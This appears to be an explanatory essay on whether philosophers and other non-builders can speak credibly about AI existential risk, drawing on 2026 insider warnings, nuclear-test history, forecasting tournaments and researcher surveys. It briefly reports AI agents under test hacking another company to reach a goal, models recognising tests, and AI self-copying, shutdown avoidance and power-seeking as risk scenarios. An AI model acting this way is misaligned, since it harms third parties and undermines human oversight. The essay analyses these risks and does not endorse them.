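# Whether a philosopher who does not build systems can speak credibly about technological existential risk

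## What is the dispute about, and who counts as an outsider?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. Asteroids and supervolcanoes pose such risks, but most of the modern literature concerns technologies: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and, most of all recently, artificial intelligence. Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who have never built an AI system. The usual example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Critics have long questioned whether such people have the standing to speak about AI. In September 2026 another dispute about credentials began, this time over the standing of people who build AI systems.

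### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. He spent only four months of that time at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. In posts on X he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

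Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), backed him the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* noted that the figure was his own and not his employer's. Both men said that current models pose no extinction risk. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, they fear a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

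The Irish Times soon mixed up the details, reporting a chance above 10% by 2030. That combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and shortens the period from ten years to about four.

The science writer Philip Ball complained in Prospect that journalists had hardly asked where these claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. He quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, reporters listen credulously to industry figures, whether elated or terrified, but ignore critics or label them sceptics. Bender goes further in an interview, El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), where she says the apocalyptic and utopian stories are the same, because both present all-powerful machines as inevitable and imminent, and both help to sell the product.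 Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, likewise blames the technology industry for talking the press into a panic.

None of these critics thinks AI is harmless. Ball lists disinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies as harms, and Bode grants that hurried adoption could kill people at scale. They object to the claim that AI could cause human extinction, and to how easily the people making it got a hearing. Ball also relies on experts, including a linguist, a cognitive scientist, a scholar of science policy and an ethicist, so his complaint is partly that the press consulted people with the wrong credentials.

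### The opposite complaint

Ten years earlier the builders were on the other side. Builders, or practitioners, are the people who design, make or run the technology under discussion. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, observed that the people who saw no problem with AI tended to work in AI. One of them, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, attacked Bostrom in MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), which included the line "Ask the people who should really know." About 25% of the AI researchers he surveyed answered that superintelligence would never arrive, and 92% placed it beyond the foreseeable horizon, according to BioEdge. One respondent called Bostrom "a professional scare monger".

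In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not addressed the argument that made Bostrom's book influential. They also pointed out that he had criticized Bostrom for relying on surveys of AI researchers and then relied on one himself. The survey is also limited because estimating when superintelligence will arrive does little to show whether it would be dangerous. Russell is a computer scientist, so the exchange was not simply between AI researchers and an outsider.

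The roboticist Rodney Brooks put the credential objection more bluntly. In the interview reposted as *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he said that Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had both called AI an existential threat, "don't work in AI". The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) was more careful. He allowed that philosophers may comment on the future of a science, and said that two of them, Hubert Dreyfus and Daniel Dennett, had done AI a great deal of good by questioning its foundations. He objected to Bostrom for declaring the whole field socially dangerous without a detailed diagnosis of its methods, goals and successes. Wilks contrasted him with Joseph Weizenbaum, who also warned the public about his own creation, the early conversation program ELIZA, but had at least "built it first".

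Wilks expects a critic to know how the technology works, and his argument does not depend on his remark about Weizenbaum. Building systems is one way to gain that knowledge, but whether it is the only way is a separate question.

A listener who followed Etzioni's advice would have been reassured by his respondents in 2016 and alarmed by Coxon and Hubinger in 2026. This may not be a flaw in the advice, since AI systems changed enormously in between, but it means neither side can count on the builders' lasting support.

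The objection also applies to people who doubt the danger. Carissa Véliz, who teaches philosophy at Oxford's institute for AI ethics and has written a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that forecasts of extinction are guesses shaped by what the forecasters want. She does not build AI systems either. If not building them disqualifies Bostrom from saying that AI might destroy humanity, it also disqualifies Véliz from saying that the fear is overblown. Bender is harder to classify. She is a computational linguist, so language models are close to her subject, but TIME notes that she does not consider herself an AI researcher. Sorting speakers by whether they build AI would split both camps. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) names Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the technology, and Bostrom, a philosopher, among those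 who raise the alarm. It names Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, and Nick Clegg, a former politician, among the critics.

### What the main terms cover

"Existential" has a narrower meaning than headlines suggest, though it covers more than extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recalls two public statements from 2023. An open letter in March raised the question of whether people should risk losing control of their civilization, and a one-sentence statement two months later placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both outcomes can qualify, since a permanent loss of control could destroy humanity's prospects even if everyone survived. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's population would not qualify by itself if the survivors could rebuild.

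The definition of a builder covers only "the technology under discussion," so building robots does not make Brooks a builder of large language models. Strictly, superintelligence has no builders, because nobody has made one. Coxon and Hubinger worked on systems that might lead to it, but like Bostrom, they have never seen the machine they warn about. They may still be much better placed than he is to say how near it is.

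Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, a paper on people who pass judgment outside their own field, defines an expert as someone who has enough relevant evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. By a field he means a set of questions, which may be far narrower than a university department. The definition doesn't mention jobs or degrees. Ballantyne separates expertise from social standing, which is what people usually ascribe when they call someone an expert in a vast discipline. Bender seems to think the press was giving people this kind of standing. An expert can also be wrong. Isaac Newton held many mistaken views but was an expert on the physics of his day, because he had the evidence then available and could weigh it. An expert can also report that a question is open, which may be the most useful report to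 have on a subject like this one.

### Three things "credible" can mean

People who argue about whether a speaker is credible often have different properties in mind, and a speaker can have one without the others.

People who call a speaker credible may mean that the speaker is likely to be right. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, describes experts as people whose greater capacities or evidence make them significantly more reliable than others at answering questions in a domain. A weather forecaster can demonstrate reliability with a record of past forecasts. There is no such record for human extinction, because it has not happened and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it did. Anyone who calls Hubinger or Véliz likely to be right about it must therefore rely on something other than past success at predicting extinctions.

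Or they may mean that the speaker is entitled to make the claim. Philosophers discuss this as the norm of assertion, the rule for when it is proper to state something as fact. This entitlement is epistemic, meaning it depends on truth, evidence and knowledge. *The knowledge norm of assertion* distinguishes it from moral and prudential permission. A person who knows something is epistemically entitled to assert it, but can still do wrong by saying it out of cruelty. On the dominant philosophical view, one should assert only what one knows. That standard would rule out stating flatly either that AI will kill everyone or that it never could.

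Ordinary speakers seem to apply a looser rule. In experiments described in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, participants judged false beliefs nearly as assertible as true ones if the speaker had good reasons for them. Belief without good reasons was not enough. Under this rule, a philosopher with good reasons may say that a technology looks dangerous, even if that turns out to be wrong. Hedging also reduces the support a claim needs, as when Hubinger offered a personal estimate rather than a prediction.

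Véliz's main objection to the forecasts is that panic raises the risk, because frightened people hand power to whoever promises safety. This objection is moral and prudential, and it could be correct even if the forecasts were well supported.

In the remaining sense, a credible speaker is one whom a stranger should believe without being able to check the claim. Defining experts as people with special access to the truth is little use here because, as *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* explains, one would already have to know the truth to identify them. Levy describes a trustworthy expert as someone who testifies for epistemic reasons, roughly because the evidence points that way, and whose expertise fits the claim. Sincerity and fit need separate support. Coxon left before his shares vested and said that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic,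 which is some evidence that he means what he says, but not that he can judge the odds of extinction. Bender's suggestion that the warnings are a sales strategy also bears on sincerity, and the warnings could be true even if they serve that purpose.

### Kinds of non-builder

The people who do not build systems have little else in common. Philosophers such as Bostrom and Véliz examine what "superintelligence" means, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and what a probability of extinction could be based on. Some have worked close to the technology; the ethicist Shannon Vallor, whom Ball cites as an authority, once worked at Google. Risk analysts break a possible disaster into a sequence of events and estimate the probability of each from accident records, tests or specialists' judgments, as they have long done for nuclear reactors.

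Forecasters estimate the probability that something will happen by a given date, and are scored when the date comes. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range predictions. The Irish Times cites a study involving 89 of them that put the chance of extinction through AI by the end of the century at 0.38%, and a group of nine "expert forecasters" who put the chance of a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, but she takes the gap between the estimates as a sign that everyone is clueless. Some of the gap arises because the second group was asked about the death of most people rather than everyone, over a period about a hundred years longer.

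Sociologists of science study the people who make the claims and how their ideas win belief, money and political attention. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a sociologist of science and technology, and Jascha Bareis, a political scientist, founded a group devoted to what they call Hype Studies. Interviewed with Belsunces Gonçalves in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), Bareis says they started from the observation that nobody can hype alone, so the whole society around a claim needs study. Such work might explain why Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views when, as Ball points out, others had been issuing the same warning for years, but it could not by itself settle whether the warning is true.

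Hawking and Rees, whom Brooks criticized, fit none of these descriptions. They were eminent scientists from another field, and much of the public's trust in them came from their work on the universe.

### A question that spans several fields

Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence, skills or both from two or more fields. His example is the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, on which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all have something to contribute. A question can be hybridized even when only one field is working on it, so a survey confined to AI researchers does not turn "could this technology destroy us?" into a question about AI research. For AI, the answer draws on at least five bodies of knowledge:

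- Machine learning, for how capable the systems may become and how soon, and whether training can give them dependable aims. Coxon's observation that models now recognise when someone is testing them belongs here.
- Computer security, for whether a system could escape confinement and seize other machines. In July 2026 AI models under test at OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face. How far such an attack could spread is a question for people who study networks.
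- Biology, for whether an AI system could help someone make a pathogen that kills on a vast scale. Ball suspects that this would be hard to do in practice, and the answer turns partly on laboratory work that no chatbot performs.
- Politics, for whether companies and states can slow down together. Coxon says that competitors under pressure skip steps in oversight, and he has floated a temporary ban on improving the models.
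- Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its goals and beliefs. It bears on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. It also bears on how much a society should give up to avoid a small chance of an enormous loss.

Coxon's case involves several of these. He argues that superhuman systems are near, that they will be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and that the companies cannot stop because each expects the others to carry on. Pretraining research gives him direct evidence for the first claim. His evidence for the last is what colleagues told him inside two companies, which is valuable testimony but not a study of how rivals reach agreements.

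Ballantyne concludes that people who take up hybridized questions will often lack expertise in at least one of the fields involved. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to decide which of these people are trespassing, and doubts one of Ballantyne's examples, the biologist Richard Dawkins writing about religion. The same difficulty arises over extinction. Bostrom and Véliz are the outsiders if it is treated as a question in machine learning, but Coxon and Hubinger are if it is treated as a question about politics or rational choice.

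## Do the people who build a technology know its dangers best?

Coxon's work on pretraining gave him first-hand evidence of how fast language models are improving, which no philosopher has. Builders of most technologies have a similar advantage, but it is less clear how far it extends to knowing the dangers. An old philosophical idea about makers, two predictions by the designers of nuclear weapons, and several years of forecasting tournaments and surveys on AI all bear on this question.

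### Maker's knowledge

In 1710 the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico proposed that the true and the made are interchangeable, meaning that people fully know only what they have made. On this view, geometers can be certain about triangles because people define the points and lines that make them up, while only God fully understands nature, because only God made it. Vico later extended the idea to history, arguing that people can understand laws and institutions because people created them.

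The philosopher Luciano Floridi gave this tradition a modern form in his 2018 article *What a Maker's Knowledge Could Be*. In his example, Alice knows that Bob's coffee is sweet because she has just put two spoons of sugar in it, whereas anyone else has to taste it or take her word. Her knowledge comes from having made the coffee sweet, not from examining it.

A reactor engineer has the same sort of knowledge about where the control rods are and what they contain. This is an advantage in judging danger, since many accidents start with a component that outsiders have never heard of. But the knowledge covers only what the maker put in. Alice can know that she added two spoons of sugar without knowing whether Bob is diabetic. Vico also thought that human knowledge of nature is always incomplete, which limits how far his principle can help engineers. A bomb combines a human design with natural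 processes that nobody designed. Its makers know the design because they made it, but they must investigate the natural processes as any other physicist would.

### The atmosphere and Castle Bravo

In 1942, physicists working on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They feared that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction around the planet. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others examined whether such reactions could release energy faster than the air could dissipate it. They calculated that the reactions could not, and the first nuclear test went ahead in July 1945.

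Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the test. They deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a runaway reaction and still found that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. But they added that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they recommended further work.

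This is probably the best historical case for trusting builders. The project was secret, so nobody outside it could have known how hot the explosion would be, and the people inside both noticed the danger and ruled it out. Still, only part of the knowledge they used came from being builders. The temperature depended on their design, but any competent physicist with the figures could have used nuclear physics to check how nitrogen would behave at that temperature.

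Homeland Security Newswire asks AI companies for the same discipline, citing a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The article points out that most people cannot assess the most advanced models for themselves, so those who build them have a particular responsibility when they speak of catastrophe. The demand is reasonable, but AI builders would struggle to meet it as Bethe did. He could compare energy gained with energy lost, whereas AI researchers have no similarly precise theory linking how they train a system to what it will do years later.

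The bomb designers also made a serious mistake. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. They had misjudged the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. They counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and treated lithium-7 as effectively inert. But fast neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7 too, producing more tritium and more free neutrons. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

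The designers knew exactly how much lithium-7 they had put in but were wrong about what it would do, and Vico would not have expected makers to have special authority on that second question. The physicists also used different methods for the two predictions. For the atmosphere, they looked for an upper limit and made pessimistic assumptions. For Bravo, they made a best estimate that left out a reaction, and although they were excellent physicists, it was too low by a factor of two and a half. This suggests asking builders how they arrived at a reassurance.

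### Systems that nobody designed part by part

The designers of Castle Bravo at least chose every component. The makers of a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, choose its general structure, the data it learns from and the measure of success. An algorithm then sets the billions of numbers inside the network, adjusting them a little at a time so that the network's outputs score better on that measure. Researchers can so far explain only a small part of a large network's behaviour by inspecting these numbers.

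In Floridi's example, AI developers know what they put into the cup, but they have to taste the result like everyone else. They learn what a model can do by testing it, and the tests sometimes surprise them. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, which involved about 700 of OpenAI's agents, as an example of AI systems doing something dangerous or illegal to reach a goal people had set.

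Builders still have one large advantage, because they see models months before release and see failed experiments that their employers never publish. But this knowledge comes from access, which can be shared. An outside evaluator with the same models and records could learn most of what builders learn from them, without having built anything.

### When intuition deserves trust

Builders might also sense dangers that they cannot fully put into words, as an experienced fire commander may sense that a floor is about to collapse. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when to trust such intuitions in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds, yet to their surprise they largely agreed.

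Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person must have had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies can meet both conditions, because infections have early signs and the nurses soon learn which babies were ill. People who pick stocks get plenty of feedback, but share prices are too irregular for them to learn much from it. Kahneman and Klein also warned that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy, since people can feel just as sure when these conditions are missing.

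Human extinction meets neither condition, because there are no past cases to learn the cues from and there would be no feedback afterwards. Smaller accidents give builders some practice, but relying on it means assuming that extinction would resemble a small accident on a larger scale. Experience of small accidents cannot confirm that assumption.

Much of a builder's daily work meets the conditions for skilled intuition. An engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs, and found out within days how each one ended, may well sense that a run is going wrong before being able to say why. Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, and may not notice where their skill ends. An AI researcher could easily carry confidence from training runs over to predictions about the fate of humanity without realizing it.

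The estimates that insiders gave in September 2026 are consistent with this. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several. Besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within ten years, it includes about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who gave no date in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures cover different periods and assume different conditions, so they contradict one another less than they seem to. But long experience at leading AI companies has evidently not led these people to similar estimates.

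The two conditions apply to intuition, not to explicit argument. Bethe had never seen a test of whether the atmosphere would ignite, but he did not need to, because he had a calculation that colleagues could check. A builder can likewise have a good argument that AI is dangerous without trustworthy instincts about it. The argument would be just as good if a philosopher made it, provided the philosopher had the facts right.

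### Knowing the machine but not the means of harm

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, has raised a different doubt about insiders. According to Talking Points Memo, he observed that most people at AI companies who predict extinction know very little about the fields the catastrophe would involve. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone with an engineered virus is making a claim about virology and public health, and experience in training language models doesn't help with either.

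Marcus thought that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon, but he called Coxon's account of how people think at the two companies plausible and disturbing. Marcus seems right to separate the two, since what Coxon saw inside the companies does not cover the steps by which a capable computer program could kill everyone. Talking Points Memo adds that those steps require many links between computer code and the physical world, and that it is unclear whether those links exist.

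An AI company can hire virologists, and a researcher can consult them, so the gap Marcus describes isn't permanent. His point also counts against confident reassurance from builders, because an engineer who says that no AI system could cause a pandemic is also making a claim about virology.

### A tournament between experts and generalists

Part of the dispute can be tested by asking people for predictions and waiting to see which come true. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, began such a test with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts in subjects relevant to existential risk. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they deliberated in four stages, with incentives both to predict accurately and to write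 explanations that improved other people's predictions.

The two groups ended the tournament far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the medians were 20% and 9%. In percentage points, the groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war. The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% for extinction through AI, which Véliz thought nearer the truth, also comes from this tournament.

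Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. If their high estimates for AI came mainly from knowledge of AI, they would have little reason to be unusually worried about nuclear war. This suggests that a general outlook on risk accounts for some of the difference in estimates.

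By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

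The experts did better on AI. The institute looked at four outcomes that had occurred and compared the probabilities each group had given them in 2022.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
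| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, but the superforecasters were surprised more. This is some evidence that knowing a field helps people predict it, though all four outcomes reflect the same rapid improvement in language models and so are closer to one observation than to four. The results on climate technology suggest that experts may instead simply expect all technology to advance quickly. That would make their predictions more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median prediction had been $4.50 and the experts' had been $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the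 experts did so by more.

People close to AI did better in a more recent exercise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed predictions from a group that it describes, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals. Their median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research and development. Three-quarters of the group also gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so worry about extinction is at least compatible with good forecasting over a year. Benchmarks also come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because scores have followed fairly steady trends and forecasters learn the results within months.

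These results don't show whom to believe about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge long-range predictions, but it found correlations close to zero between participants' scores and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently take either side. The scores cover only 38 questions, and the next group will be settled in 2030. One of those is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, so the tournament relies on a philosopher who does not build systems to judge whether developers have succeeded.

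The tournament also cannot show whether builders judge better than non-builders, because it did not sort people that way. Analysts classified applicants as experts based on their publications and work history, so someone who had published on the risks of AI could count as an expert without ever having trained a model. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated existential risk as a priority. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange conclusions.

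Small probabilities are hard to elicit. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people who answered in odds instead of percentages put the risk of extinction about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but nobody had measured it.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people who were worried about AI risk and eleven who were sceptical of it, to find out why they disagreed. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants were all experts in the field. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent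 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These small changes did not come mainly from the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement.

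The two sides agreed on much of what AI builders might be expected to know. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how long it would then take for AI to become far more capable than people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Research on AI systems is relevant to what goals they develop, but much less so to how society would respond.

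The two sides approached these questions from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when large mammals disappeared after people reached new continents. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. The comparison with large mammals is a partial answer to Marcus, because it does not depend on any particular weapon. But the evidence for it comes from ecology and prehistory, in which AI builders have no special training.

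The participants' best crux was whether evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of a set of very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Some sceptics also considered their own low estimates for this century alarmingly high.

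The study was small, and its participants were chosen because they disagreed. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community suggested the worried experts. The gap between 20% and 0.12% therefore cannot show how far experts and generalists differ on average, and it is even weaker evidence about builders.

### Asking AI researchers directly

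AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of people who do technical work on AI, with four rounds since 2016. It collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake.

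In one question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. The wording fits the definition of existential risk well, but the figures are therefore not estimates of extinction alone. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more, with some as high as 100%. He concludes that non-experts can usually trust a consensus among experts, but that the field has no consensus here.

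Half of the respondents gave a figure of at least 10%, so concern about the subject is not limited to a few eccentrics. Yet people with similar training, who attend the same conferences, gave answers that differ by a factor of 25 or more. Their technical knowledge may inform their estimates, but it leaves a great deal of uncertainty.

Researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the same survey, their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but for the automation of every occupation it was 2098. The two events sound almost the same, and the survey team could not fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, found the same problem in the previous round. It adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what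 the field can achieve.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of its questions took existential risk for granted. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said these questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others with his views also refused, the published figures are too high. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. The dispute is hard to settle because nine in ten of those invited do not answer.

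A different study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, found that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Portfolio rightly notes that this does not contradict the other survey. A researcher may give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fake videos from day to day. But the difference between the results shows that what builders appear to think depends heavily on which question they are asked.

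Many of these respondents train models for their research, so they are closer to being builders than the tournament's experts are, but they probably do not build the largest models. AI Impacts' researchers think that staff at the leading companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its addresses.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closer to separating the two groups. It reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth, but 25 interviews cannot establish why. Company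 researchers may have seen evidence that the academics lacked. People who expect explosive growth may also choose to work where they think it will happen, or working there, with a financial stake in success, may change what they expect.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists and company staff, so "expert" again does not mean "builder". Some of the panel's percentages need careful reading. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its first report because it had presented a figure as a plain probability when the figure was the experts' guess about how many fellow panellists would later choose a given answer.

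Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about catastrophes. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, so the answers are not estimates of existential risk. The experts answered for two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it progresses rapidly and by 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

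The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI improves slowly, and at 1% and 10% if it improves rapidly. Rapid improvement therefore makes the estimate for the century about five times higher, and builders have the best evidence about the speed of improvement. Someone who accepts the panel's reasoning should listen closely to builders on that subject, even while doubting their views on other subjects.

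The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster thought this 70% likely by 2050, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, but they were slightly more worried about this smaller disaster. Most forecasters expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The operators of infrastructure and computer networks have records of many past failures.

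## When is it a fault to judge outside one's own field?

Extinction risk spans so many fields that anyone who estimates it has to rely on some they have never studied. Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when someone competent in one field passes judgment in another where they lack the evidence or the skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. When researchers tested this and found no such effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

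Ballantyne objects to confident opinions about questions outside one's field, but he does not object to people looking into them. By this standard, Pauling would have done nothing wrong by reading the medical literature and pressing for trials of vitamin C, but he was at fault for being sure of the answer.

### Why trespassers should be less confident

A philosopher might conclude from instrumental convergence that advanced AI will probably seize power, since an AI can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off.

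Ballantyne describes three ways in which experts can fall short outside their own field. They may have the skills to weigh the other field's evidence but not the evidence itself, like a philosopher trained in statistics who has never looked at the results of safety tests on AI models. They may have the evidence but not the skills, like a philosopher who has read those results but cannot tell a well-designed test from a bad one. They may also lack both.

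According to Ballantyne, a person who notices that she is in any of these positions has a reason to lower her confidence, unless she has a good defence, meaning a reason to think that she has broken no rule of good judgment. Philosophers call the reason to lower her confidence higher-order evidence, because it concerns how she formed her belief and not whether the belief is true. For example, learning that she has ignored machine learning gives her evidence that she reached her conclusion in an unreliable way, but no evidence about what AI systems will do.

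Ignoring evidence is sometimes reasonable. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic who has two reliable tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. If the quick test shows no fault, the mechanic can sensibly skip the long one. The philosopher can't reason this way about AI because she knows that her question is hybridized, meaning that it draws on several fields. She therefore has reason to doubt that her own field's methods are enough.

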